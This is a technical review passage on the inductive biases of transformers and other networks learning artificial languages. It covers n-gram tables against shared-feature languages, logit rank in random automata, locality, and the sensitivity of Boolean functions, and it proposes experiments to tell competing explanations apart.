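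A short run is especially risky because transformers can stall at simpler solutions, and a score taken during a stall would look like an inability to learn the language. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) describes this in transformers that must infer an n-gram model from their input. Their predictions are uniform at first, then follow the frequencies of single symbols, then those of pairs. Between these steps, the test loss stays flat for long stretches, at the levels of estimators that use shorter histories. The paper proves that the gradient approaches zero at such solutions in the limit of infinite weights and sequence length.

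Fixed tables can cause similar trouble. *Local to Global* (2024) studies a chain of zeros and ones in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, so the table has two free numbers. A single-layer transformer can always match this table exactly, but the training loss can also have other local minima, depending on the two numbers and on whether the input and output layers share weights. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) reports that transformers trained on certain simple higher-order sources seem to learn only the overall frequencies of the symbols. Svete and colleagues' transformers learned the tables with n = 2, so they were not stuck in this way there. The results don't show whether the transformers were stuck at n = 6, because they include test scores for finished models but no training curves.

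Simply making more passes over the same strings could make matters worse. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained transformers on a source whose next token depends only on the previous one, which is again a table with n = 2. They used 2 million training tokens, about as many as Svete and colleagues, and 8,000 updates. Because they knew the entropy H of the source, they could split the final loss on held-out data into four parts:

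final loss = H + (L_abundant − H) + (L_min − L_abundant) + (final loss − L_min)

L_abundant is the loss that a model of the same size reaches with plentiful data, and L_min is the lowest loss during training on the small corpus. The three differences measure what the model fails to learn even with plentiful data, how much the small corpus raises its lowest loss, and how much memorising raises the loss afterwards. In Shin and Kim's runs, the training loss fell far below H, which is possible only by memorising the sample, and the held-out loss rose after its minimum. With plentiful data that did not repeat, the loss rose by at most 0.004 nats.

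We would learn much more about the n-gram tables from the same split than from a single score. Svete and colleagues mention early stopping only for the neural n-gram model, so some of the transformers' 67.06 may come from overfitting. A fair test of longer training needs new strings, and an artificial language can generate as many as needed.

### Predictability

Counting improves from 50.35 on the 16-symbol table to 3.11 on the dense language of the same size, more likely because the dense language is more predictable than because shorter histories are more informative in it. Some count-based estimators do use shorter histories, but dropping one of five equally important symbols should usually raise the figure by more than 3.11, which is less than 0.1 per symbol.

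The published recipe would make the dense languages very predictable. With n = 6, h has 5 × 16 = 80 coordinates, and the two factors of the output matrix have inner dimension R. All the entries are standard normal, so each logit is a sum of 80 × R terms, each a product of three independent standard normal numbers, with variance 1. With R = 16, each logit has a variance of 1,280 and a standard deviation of about 36.

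With logits this large, softmax usually gives one symbol nearly all the probability. Among sixteen normal draws with a standard deviation of 36, the largest exceeds the second largest by about 17 on average, and a gap of 17 makes the top symbol about 24 million times as likely as the second. The top two logits are sometimes close, but the top symbol still gets about 97% of the probability on average. The entropy is about 0.08 nats per symbol, compared with 1.17 for the table. Svete and colleagues do not state the rank of the small dense languages, but even rank 2 gives logits with a standard deviation of about 13.

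In such a language, most strings follow a few common paths and differ mainly in where they stop, so a test string can be absent from the training set and still contain almost no new histories. A learner could do well by memorising these paths, without using shared features. The small dense languages are therefore a poor control for the tables of the same size, although they show the clearest contrast in the main results.

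There is some reason to doubt that the code follows the recipe literally. For rank 16, the recipe gives even larger standard deviations at n = 8 and n = 12, about 42 and 53, yet counting does much worse there. With 64 symbols, its result rises from 2.11 at n = 4 to 58.17 at n = 12. The rise doesn't rule out near-determinism, because at n = 12 a single rare symbol changes the next eleven histories, but it is steep for languages with so little randomness. The code is public, and checking whether it rescales the logits, or computing each language's average next-symbol entropy, would settle the question.

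### A better-matched pair

The one-hot languages allow a comparison that depends less on the scale of the dense logits. The one with n = 4 and 64 symbols has 262,144 full histories, close to the 248,832 of the table with n = 6 and 12 symbols. The two also have nearly the same amount of data per history, and counting scores nearly the same on both.

| Language | Histories | Free numbers | Counting | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
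|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot, n = 4, 64 symbols | 262,144 | about 12,000 | 16.78 | −1.14 | 0.63 |
| table, n = 6, 12 symbols | 248,832 | about 2.7 million | 17.34 | 79.77 | 77.95 |

The two languages are equally hard to learn by counting, but both networks learn the one-hot language almost perfectly and barely improve on a uniform guess for the table. If the one-hot language was generated as described, it is also less predictable than the table. Its logits are sums of three standard normal numbers, so they have a standard deviation of 1.7. This gives an entropy of about 3 nats per symbol, roughly that of an even choice among 20 of the 64 symbols. The table's entropy is 0.97 nats, less than that of an even choice among three.

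The match is not perfect, because the model has to read five symbols for the table instead of three, but the transformers also scored 10.36 on the one-hot language with n = 8 and 64 symbols, where they had to read seven. The rank of 16 in the heading of the one-hot results is a bigger worry. If this means Svete and colleagues built the output matrix from two factors, the logits would be four times as large, and the one-hot language would be more predictable than the table.

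Even with this doubt, the pair is better evidence for the benefit of sharing than the small dense languages are. The contrast is not specific to transformers, since the network without attention shows it too. Short training could also explain the contrast, because a run long enough to learn 12,000 numbers may be much too short to learn 2.7 million.

### Three readings and the runs that would separate them

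The reading that transformers specifically prefer shared features has the least support. The neural n-gram model does better than the transformers on the shared-feature languages and worse on the tables at n = 4, so the transformer has the weaker preference. The difference in dropout makes this comparison uncertain, but that uncertainty is not evidence for a preference specific to transformers.

Another possible explanation is that every network with learned features shares what it learns across histories, which helps when the language has shared features and hurts when it doesn't. This fits the matched pair and the larger dense languages, where both networks beat counting. Similarly, outside this experiment, Someya and colleagues found that both LSTMs and transformers did worse when nearby symbols were less informative. But two networks with different training settings are a small sample,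 and the log-linear model adds little evidence because it fails even on tables it can represent.

The remaining explanation, that training on the tables was short and the dense languages were easier, can account for at most part of the contrast. It is plausible for the small dense languages because their logits are nearly deterministic, and it remains open for the large tables because the training curves are missing. But at n = 12 with 64 symbols, counting scores 58.17 on dense languages while the neural n-gram model scores 7.71, so the networks must generalize to some extent to histories they have not seen.

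The evidence therefore supports a benefit from sharing, but not one that belongs to transformers alone. How much of the failure on tables would survive longer training is unknown. Three runs would help, each with a transformer, a neural n-gram model and an LSTM under the same limits on data, updates and dropout:

| Run | If only transformers prefer shared features | If all these networks do | If short training and easy languages explain the contrast |
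|---|---|---|---|
| 8-symbol table with n = 6, fresh strings, 100 times as many updates | Transformers lag behind the other networks | All networks learn it much more slowly than a matched shared-feature language | All networks soon approach a divergence of zero |
| Dense language with its rows randomly reassigned to histories | Only transformers get much worse | All networks get much worse | Scores hardly change |
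| Dense language with its logits scaled down to the table's entropy | Transformers keep a larger advantage over the table than the others | All networks keep a large advantage over the table | The advantage mostly disappears |

The most direct test is to reassign the rows among the histories. The shuffled language has the same next-symbol distributions as the original, so each row is as predictable as before, but similar histories no longer have similar rows. Reassigning only a tenth or half of the rows would also show how much sharing a network needs. Reassignment would change how often each history occurs, so counting's score would need to be checked on both versions. For the scaling run with 16 symbols, the standard deviation of the logits would have to fall from 36 to between 2 and 3.

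The runs should record the score throughout training, because a preference may disappear with more training. Transformers can memorise arbitrary data if they see each item often enough, so any of the networks might eventually learn the 8-symbol table. A network with a preference would then need more strings and updates to reach a given divergence on the table than on a shared-feature language of the same predictability. Comparing the recorded scores with the best possible scores from the last two, three and four symbols would also show whether training had stopped on a plateau. Svete and colleagues' transformers took about 30 minutes each to train, so a run with a hundred times as many updates would take about two days.

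## Random automata and the rank of the logits

A table and a dense language differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects how well a network learns them. In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) varied the rank of the logits more directly. They built several versions of each random automaton, with the same structure but logits of different rank, and measured how well recurrent networks and transformers learned each version.

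### A language with two states

A probabilistic finite-state automaton moves between a fixed number of states, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol and for stopping. The following automaton has two states and starts in Even:

| State | a | b | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.7, stay in Even | 0.2, go to Odd | 0.1 |
| Odd | 0.2, stay in Odd | 0.7, go to Even | 0.1 |

To generate "abb", the automaton emits a (probability 0.7), emits b and moves to Odd (0.2), emits b and returns to Even (0.7), and stops (0.1). The probability of the string is the product, 0.0098.

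The state records whether the number of b's so far is even or odd. Every b affects the state, however far back it is, so no n-gram model can give these probabilities exactly. But all histories that lead to the same state share a row of probabilities, so the language has only two rows.

This automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state. Borenstein and colleagues used only deterministic automata. They did not study automata in which the string doesn't reveal the state, which they left for later work.

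### Rank in two small tables

Suppose an automaton has three states and three possible next symbols: a, b and stop. Here are two possible sets of logits for it, in that order:

| State | Low rank | Full rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, −2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |

In the low-rank table, every row is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the rank is 1. A learner that has found this direction needs only one more number for each state. In the full-rank table, no row is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 3 and a learner can't work out any row from the others.

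The lower the rank, therefore, the more the states share. A logit table with 16 states and 17 next symbols has 32 free numbers at rank 1 and 272 at rank 16, one for each entry. The full-rank automaton is an arbitrary table with one row per state, and the low-rank one is a shared-feature distribution.

### How large the hidden state must be

Borenstein and colleagues call the vector h the hidden state. Their theorem concerns automata that have no redundant states and give every string a positive probability. If the logits of such an automaton have rank R, any neural model with the same probabilities needs a hidden state of at least R numbers. The theorem applies a limit that Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, found for neural language models in general.

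The proof compares the two sets of logits. Let t be the automaton's logits after some history, and E h the model's. Softmax turns them into the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant added to every logit:

t = E h + c·**1**

Here **1** is a vector of ones, and c can differ between histories. If h has D numbers, then E has D columns, and every t is a linear combination of those columns and **1**. The vectors t therefore span at most D + 1 dimensions. Since they span R dimensions, D must be at least R − 1.

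This is one less than the theorem claims. The published proof assumes that E h must cover all R directions by itself, but the constant can supply one of them. The full-rank table is a counterexample. Subtracting 2/3 from each of its logits leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives the rows (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, −2/3, 4/3). These rows sum to zero, so their rank is 2, and a model with a hidden state of two numbers can match this automaton exactly. Yang, Dai and colleagues' original bound already allows for the constant. *Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same bound by showing that the log-probabilities from a softmax over d-dimensional inputs lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions.

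The theorem is correct as stated if R means the lowest rank of any logit table with the same probabilities. Subtracting each row's mean from its logits produces a table with this lowest rank. The correction should make no difference to the experiment, because all the tested ranks are below the number of next symbols, and subtracting the means almost never lowers the rank of a random table of that kind.

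A large enough h is necessary but not sufficient, because the network must also keep track of the state. Svete and Cotterell (2023) prove in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* that the number of neurons a simple recurrent network needs to do this can grow at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of symbols. For 16 states and 16 symbols, this product is 256, while the rank is at most 16.

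### The experiment

Borenstein and colleagues drew the number of states and the number of symbols from 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16, and chose the transitions at random. They filled a table of logits from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, then computed the closest table of rank 1, of rank 2, of rank 4 and so on. This gave up to eight automata with the same transitions. To keep strings within the transformers' limit of 256 symbols, they discarded the half of the automata with the longest expected strings. The remaining automata had an expected string length of at most 46.

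They sampled 20,000 strings from each of 2,100 automata and set aside at least 2,000 of each sample for testing. They trained one LSTM and one transformer on each sample at each of seven hidden sizes D (2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16), or about 15,000 models of each kind. Each model trained for only two passes over the data in batches of 32, which is at most about 1,100 updates.

A linear regression then predicted the KL divergence over whole strings, in bits. Each coefficient is the change in divergence when a property increases by one standard deviation.

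| Property | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| intercept (average case) | 8.72 | 13.5 |
| rank | 4.10 | 2.99 |
| expected string length | 3.21 | 11.70 |
| entropy of the language | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| hidden size D | −0.63 | −2.76 |
| number of states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| number of symbols | 0.22 (not significant) | 2.10 |
| states × symbols | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.64 |
| smaller of states and symbols | −0.15 (not significant) | −1.36 |

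As in the n-gram experiment, languages with higher rank are harder to learn, but here the effect is weaker in transformers than in LSTMs, which have no attention. Increasing rank by one standard deviation adds 47% to the LSTMs' average divergence and 22% to the transformers'. Rank has the largest coefficient for LSTMs, while string length and entropy matter more than rank for transformers.

The two largest transformer coefficients, a positive one for string length and a negative one for entropy, are hard to interpret separately. Longer strings raise the divergence even if each prediction is equally good. They also tend to raise the language's entropy, which, as Someya and colleagues note, equals the average uncertainty per symbol times one more than the expected length. The two effects therefore partly cancel. At a fixed length, higher entropy means more random symbols, and Borenstein and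 colleagues suggest that such languages are easier to learn because randomness is trivial to imitate.

LSTMs did better than transformers overall. Borenstein and colleagues suggest this may be because recurrent networks suit such languages, or because transformers need careful tuning, which was impractical for so many languages. They expect that LSTMs would still do better after tuning, but they didn't test this. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues later found an LSTM advantage that persisted with more examples. One of their tasks, like the two-state example, requires tracking whether the number of b's is odd. As examples became more common, the transformer's divergence levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. An LSTM can update its record of the state after every symbol, as the automaton does, but a transformer must work out the state from the whole history in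 a fixed number of layers.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also cite Borenstein and colleagues and Someya and colleagues as examples of work that does not account for confounders. Borenstein and colleagues set the rank themselves, which is better than only observing it, but lowering the rank also shrinks the logits. By a calculation from the published recipe, going from full rank to rank 1 in the largest automata reduces the standard deviation of the logits from 2 to about 0.9. The low-rank versions are therefore closer to uniform, so a learner loses less by guessing. The regression adjusts for entropy, but only linearly, so the rank coefficient may still include some of this effect.

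### Too small, or harder to learn

Higher rank could raise the divergence because the hidden state is too small to represent the distribution. It could also make a distribution harder to learn even when the hidden state is large enough. If the size of the hidden state were the only limit, rank should have no effect once D is at least R.

The hidden state was large enough for the rank in most runs. High ranks were rare because the rank can't exceed the number of states or the number of symbols. If the ranks followed the sampling recipe, about 71% of the automata had rank 4 or less, and D was at least R in about 85% of the runs. These estimates ignore the filter on string length, which probably removed more of the automata with large alphabets and so made high ranks even rarer.

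The coefficients can be used for a rough check of whether a lack of space explains the rank effect. If divergence increased only when R exceeded D, and in proportion to R − D, the rank coefficient would be about 1.6 times the hidden-size coefficient in magnitude for the tested ranks and sizes. The actual ratio for LSTMs is 6.5, so a lack of space can explain only a small part of their rank effect. For transformers it is 1.1, so the coefficients alone don't rule out a lack of space as the main cause.

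But a small hidden state can slow learning even when it is large enough to represent the distribution. During training, the output layer computes an error for every possible next symbol, but the layers below receive only D combinations of these errors. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that this makes the softmax bottleneck a problem for training as well as for representation, and reports that 95–99% of the training signal is lost at the output layer of neural language models. Much less of the signal should be lost here, with at most 17 possible next symbols, but the effect could still matter when D is 2 or 4. The transformers' benefit from a larger D is therefore not clear evidence that the smaller hidden states were too small to represent the distribution.

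The n-gram experiment gives stronger evidence on transformers, because their divergence was higher at rank 16 than at rank 2 even though h had 128 coordinates. Borenstein and colleagues also report that a large hidden state reduces the difficulty of high rank only "to some degree". Together with the LSTM coefficients, these results make it likely that high rank is harder to learn even when the hidden state is large enough to represent it. More training might remove the difficulty, since 1,100 updates may be enough to find one or two shared directions but not sixteen.

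The appendix doesn't make clear what D measures. It lists hidden sizes from 2 to 16, but also gives the LSTMs 64-dimensional hidden states and the transformers 128-dimensional representations. D is probably the size of a narrow last layer, because the transformers have four attention heads, and widths of 2, 6 and 10 aren't divisible by four. If the vector that enters the output matrix had 64 or 128 dimensions instead, that was enough for every automaton, and a lack of dimensions explains none of the rank effect.

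Borenstein and colleagues could test this with the models they already have. At D = 16, the hidden state is large enough for every rank in the experiment, so any remaining effect of rank must have another cause. Adding an interaction term between rank and hidden size to their regression would show whether the effect of rank shrinks as D grows. A new run would also need to keep the logits the same size across ranks.

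### Predicting from nearby symbols

As a formula, the m-local entropy that Someya and colleagues introduced is

H_m = Σ P(c) H(next symbol | c), summed over all strings c of m − 1 symbols

where P(c) is the relative frequency of c as the last m − 1 symbols, and H(next symbol | c) is the entropy of the next symbol after c. In the two-state language, the 2-local entropy is 1.26 bits, because the last symbol gives only a hint about the state. A learner that knows the whole history knows the state, which leaves 1.16 bits.

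For their English experiment, Someya and colleagues used about 200,000 sentences of *Wall Street Journal* text, around 5 million tokens. Their reversible reorderings gave 123 altered versions with the same overall entropy but higher local entropy, as these estimates show:

| Corpus | 2-local entropy | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|---|
| original | 6.67 | 2.92 |
| reversed | 6.98 | 2.98 |
| odd and even positions separated | 7.87–7.91 | 3.74–3.76 |
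| shuffled within groups of three words | 8.12 | 3.68 |
| shuffled within groups of seven words | 8.47 | 4.03 |
| shuffled across the whole sentence | 8.77 | 4.60 |

Test loss rose almost linearly with local entropy. At m = 4, a linear fit explains 92.2% of the variation in loss for LSTMs and 91.5% for transformers.

Besides changing the distance between related words, the shuffles disrupted patterns shared between positions, which may explain some of the increase in loss. In the full shuffle, every sentence length has its own fixed permutation, so a network has to learn a separate word order for each length and guess the length to determine which order applies. In the shuffles within groups, the permutation depends on the group's place in the sentence. A regularity such as "of" before "the" holds throughout ordinary English, but after these shuffles it takes a different form in different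 places.

The local entropies are estimates from n-gram models trained on the same sentences they scored, so the values for longer contexts are too low. Someya and colleagues checked the method on automata, where they could calculate the true values. With 200,000 strings, the average error was 1.5% at m = 4 and 7.6% at m = 5. But those automata had at most 48 symbols, while English has thousands of words.

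Someya and colleagues' second experiment avoids both problems. It used 225 random automata, 25 for each combination of 16, 24 or 32 states and 32, 48 or 64 symbols, with 20,000 training strings from each. Every state has the same probability of stopping, so expected length can't confound the results, though it may have confounded Borenstein and colleagues' regression. They calculated the local entropies exactly and measured the KL divergence per symbol.

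Divergence rose with local entropy in all nine combinations, but more consistently for transformers. At m = 3, the correlation is higher for transformers in every combination, averaging 0.71 (range 0.37 to 0.86), compared with 0.39 (range 0.12 to 0.70) for LSTMs. Each combination has only 25 automata, so a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance, and about half of the LSTMs' correlations are that low. Transformers also had higher divergence overall. These results are some evidence that transformers depend more on nearby information than LSTMs do, although the English corpora show no such difference.

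### Why low rank is a different preference

Low rank and local predictability are independent properties. A two-state automaton has rank at most 2, but the symbol that decides its state can be arbitrarily far back. A random table with n = 2 has logits of nearly the highest possible rank, but the distribution of the next symbol depends only on the last one. Svete and colleagues' transformers matched counting on such tables, so high rank alone does not prevent learning when the relevant symbol is adjacent.

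Someya and colleagues' automata also separate rank from local entropy to some extent. Each state has its own random weights, so the rank should be close to the number of states in every automaton. Rank therefore hardly varies among automata with the same number of states and symbols, and it can't explain why divergence rises with local entropy among them.

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, separated rank from locality more cleanly. They generated streams of three-symbol blocks from a six-symbol alphabet. The first symbol of each block is random and determines the other two. The control languages place the streams one after another, while the test languages interleave them so that the last k symbols carry no information about the next one, for k from 1 to 8. In both, the next symbol is either uniformly random or certain,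 so a difference in rank can't explain a difference in learning.

McInnerney and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on roughly 80 million tokens from each language. Its loss came within 1% of the minimum on all of them, but it learned the interleaved languages more slowly, and the delay generally grew with k. DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing symbols from the context on both sides, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the preference for nearby information may come from predicting left to right, but the two models also encode position differently.

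These results qualify Someya and colleagues' finding, since distance alone slowed learning without raising the final loss. Someya and colleagues had far less data and stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved, so slow learning could have led to a worse final score. McInnerney and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that ordinary corpora contain more short dependencies than long ones, so models get more training on the short ones. McInnerney and colleagues' languages are very simple, with six symbols and a single fixed distance in each interleaved language. If their result carries over to the n-gram tables with n = 6, the lack of local information would explain why transformers learn the tables slowly, but not why transformers would still fail to learn them with enough data and training.

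## Boolean functions and the preference for low sensitivity

In an arbitrary table, changing one symbol of the history leads to an unrelated row, whereas in the feature-based n-gram languages it changes only one of the terms that add up to each logit. Sensitivity measures how much the output changes when one input symbol changes. Most research on it concerns Boolean functions, which map a string of n bits to a single output bit. Transformers tend to learn Boolean functions of low sensitivity, which might explain why they have trouble learning arbitrary tables.

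### Three functions

The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of bits of x that would change the output if flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2^n inputs:

s(f) = (1/2^n) Σ_x (number of bits i for which flipping bit i of x changes f(x))

A random function assigns 0 or 1 to each input by a coin toss. Flipping one of the n bits gives another input with its own coin toss, so the output changes about half the time and the average sensitivity is about n/2. If a function depends on only k of the n bits, flipping any other bit does nothing, so its average sensitivity is at most k, and about k/2 if the function of those k bits is random. Parity, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd, changes with every flip, so its average sensitivity is n, the maximum. On strings of 40 bits, the average sensitivity is about 20 for a random function,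 about 2.5 for a random function of five bits, and 40 for parity.

### From bits to next-symbol probabilities

The sensitivity of a logit can be measured by its mean squared change when one symbol of the history is replaced. Let V be the variance of the logit across histories. In a table with independent rows, the new logit is independent of the old one, so the mean squared change is 2V. If the logit is instead a sum of n−1 independent terms of equal variance, one for each symbol, only one term changes and the mean squared change is 2V/(n−1). At n = 6, this is a fifth of the value for the table.

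When the logits are large, the difference in the probabilities is smaller, because softmax gives nearly all the probability to the top symbol. With n = 6 and 16 symbols, replacing one of five equal terms changes the top symbol about half the time by a rough calculation, compared with 15 times out of 16 for a table.

Sharing also doesn't guarantee low sensitivity. The automaton that tracks whether the number of b's is even has only two rows, but changing any a to a b switches from one row to the other. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that their transformers had trouble with a similar language, so a sensitive language can be hard even when it has very few distinct rows.

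### Transformers and LSTMs on Boolean functions

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks, which compute Boolean functions even with random parameters. If all functions were equally common among such networks, flipping a random input bit would change the output about half the time. With parameters drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, transformers computed functions of much lower sensitivity than LSTMs did. With the smaller starting values used in practice, both computed functions of low sensitivity, with somewhat lower sensitivity for transformers.

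If training roughly picks at random among the parameter settings that fit the data, functions that are common at the start are also common at the end, so the starting distribution matters. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that gradient training does approximately this in a range of networks.

They then trained both networks on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks made no training errors. The labels gave no information about other strings, so the networks' outputs on those strings reflected only their biases. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended much lower in the transformers.

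The third set of experiments used functions that the networks could learn from the data:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity of all 40 bits | 40 | has trouble fitting it | learns it |
| parity of 4 bits out of 40 | 4 | learns it | fits the training data, near 50% on new strings |
| random function of 5 bits out of 50, with 10% of training labels flipped | about 2.5 | learns all ten examples | fits the training data, has trouble exceeding 75% on new strings |

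The transformers also learned the four-bit parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were flipped, reaching perfect accuracy on new, correctly labelled strings. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, so they had not fitted the flipped labels. In some runs they began to memorise the flipped labels if training continued long after that.

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the preference for low sensitivity does not directly explain these successes. They did not find out why LSTMs overfit. Transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on variable-length versions of the sparse tasks, and on two sentiment classification datasets the transformers did not consistently end with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Transformers also failed on some sparse functions, such as those that depend on five of 100 bits.

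### Why sensitive solutions are fragile

Transformers struggle to learn parity even though they can represent it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this to the shape of the loss around the parameter settings that compute sensitive functions.

When an attention head spreads its weights roughly evenly over n positions, each position receives a weight of about 1/n, so flipping one bit changes the head's average very little. Flipping any bit reverses the parity, however, so a transformer computing parity has to reverse its output in response to this small change.

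Layer normalisation can enlarge it. This step, which transformers apply in every layer, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their spread:

LayerNorm(y) = (y − mean(y)) / √(σ²(y) + ε)

Here σ² is the variance of the coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the standard deviation is 0.01 and ε is negligible, the step multiplies every difference by 100. Hahn and Rofin take the largest such factor in each layer, add 1, and call the product over the layers the blowup. They prove that

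C × (average of blowup²) ≥ s(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

where H is the number of attention heads and C grows with the size of the parameters, exponentially for some of them. For parity, s(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. Longer strings therefore require larger parameters or a larger blowup. For a function of a fixed number of bits, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the inequality requires neither.

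A large blowup makes the solution fragile because it requires a vector whose coordinates are almost equal, and a small random change to the parameters usually makes them less equal. The multiplication factor then drops, flipping the bit no longer affects the output, and the transformer computes a less sensitive function.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by sharpness, the mean squared change in the output when a small random vector is added to the parameters. They prove that if the function's outputs are +1 and −1 and the transformer is wide compared with its depth, the sharpness on long enough strings is at least about s(f)/n, however small the added vector. The bound is about 1 for parity, the same mean squared change as replacing every output with 0. It is 1/2 for a random function, and for a function that depends on only k bits it falls to zero as the strings get longer.

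The last step, from sharpness to learning, is less rigorous, because the theorem describes the loss landscape and not how training moves through it. Fragile solutions fill little of the parameter space, so random starting values will rarely land on them. Gradient training will also tend to miss them, to the extent that it favours flat regions.

The experiments agree with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority (whether most bits are ones), the first bit and the mean of the bits. In runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss suddenly fell. Hahn and Rofin kept only runs that converged, so these results also show that training can find a sharp solution at moderate lengths.

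Another experiment tested the preference for low sensitivity on new inputs. Transformers were trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. Their outputs on all 1,024 strings defined new functions, which were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers that fitted these functions on all 1,024 strings also had lower sharpness than transformers that fitted the originals.

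A scratchpad removes the difficulty by having the transformer write out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2. With the scratchpad, sharpness stayed low even on strings of around 300 bits.

These theorems cover transformers that read the whole string at once and give a single output. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the theorems extend to transformers that see only earlier symbols, as language models do.

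Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replace the average with the sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have each sensitivity. They prove that with ε = 0, almost every parameter setting gives a function with many strings of sensitivity zero once the strings are long enough. Almost no parameter setting therefore gives a function that lacks such strings at long lengths. Functions that lack them include parity, parity of four bits, and even the function that copies the first bit, whose average sensitivity is only 1. Yet transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, as Kövér and colleagues' experiments confirm. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting which functions are hard at the lengths people train on.

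*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes measuring simplicity by adding noise to all the inputs at once, because flipping them one at a time has drawbacks as a measure.

### Changing the preference

All these experiments measure a preference that standard transformers already have. Changing the preference and observing the results gives better evidence of its effects.

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this with a term in the loss. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the bits before the network saw them. The network had to learn the function of the clean string. The best guess from noisy bits is usually a smoother function, because it averages over the clean strings that could have produced those bits. By their formula, if 20% of the bits flip, the best guess for a random function has an average sensitivity of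 about 0.34n, compared with n/2 for the random function itself.

Transformers trained on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits usually failed to recover the clean function, although they did nearly as well as possible on noisy strings. This could be ordinary loss minimisation, since a smoother function than the clean one fits the noisy data better. Peters and colleagues therefore built a case in which the clean and smoother functions fit about equally well but differ greatly in sensitivity. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive one. When the loss also rewarded sensitivity, they learned the clean function, though only in a narrow range of reward sizes, so at least in this case the preference for low sensitivity determined which function they learned. When the smoother function fitted much better, the reward generally did not help.

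The other way to change the preference is to change the network. A transformer's feedforward layers apply an activation function, usually ReLU or the similar GeLU, to each number separately. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned new activation functions from data. On image tasks, the best ones were almost identical to ReLU and GeLU, but on several other tasks, functions that favour more complex solutions did better.

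Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied the method to transformers. They learned the activation functions for a task, froze them, and trained new transformers from scratch. One of their eight algorithmic tasks is an arbitrary table, in which pairs of integers from 1 to 32 map to other integers. They report large gains on all eight tasks, so part of a standard transformer's difficulty with them comes from its activation functions. The gains rarely carried over to other tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than standard transformers. On children's stories, the gain in accuracy was mostly below one percentage point, which suggests that the standard design is already close to a good one for language.

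*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to more than 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million parameters, trained on web text, Wikipedia, stories, Shakespeare, Java, Python and mathematics questions. Only 128 numbers, describing two learned functions, carry over from tuning to the new model. Tuning helped on all seven datasets. Functions tuned on language were also useful for code and did about as well as the standard ones on mathematics, but most functions tuned on mathematics made language and code worse. Functions tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the gains do not come from word frequencies alone.

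Two results from Teney and colleagues bear on how such preferences work. When they froze the random starting values of a four-layer model and trained only its embeddings, the tuned functions raised accuracy on mathematics from 22.3% to 39.5%. When they trained the whole model, the gain was only 0.8 points. The tuned models also depended less on lowering the learning rate at the end of training, which they take as a sign of wider, flatter minima. This fits Hahn and Rofin's account, in which solutions in flat regions are easier to find. However, the study did not measure sensitivity, so it doesn't show that the tuned functions changed the preference for low sensitivity.

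### Tables of short histories

Ranking the n-gram tables by sensitivity gives the right order of difficulty, since the next symbol depends on one earlier symbol at n = 2, three at n = 4 and five at n = 6. But the number of rows also rises with n, and tables with n = 4 became harder as the alphabet grew, even though the next symbol still depended on three earlier symbols.

A random function of five bits is an arbitrary table with 32 rows. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned such functions from noisy labels, even though they had to find the five relevant positions among 50. Hahn and Rofin's transformers fitted complete tables of 1,024 rows in which all ten bits mattered. High sensitivity is therefore not a major obstacle when the table is small and the transformer sees every row.

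Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't predict the failure at n = 6 either. Its bound depends on average sensitivity divided by string length. When at most five symbols are relevant, this ratio goes to zero as the strings get longer, just as it does for the tables that transformers learn.

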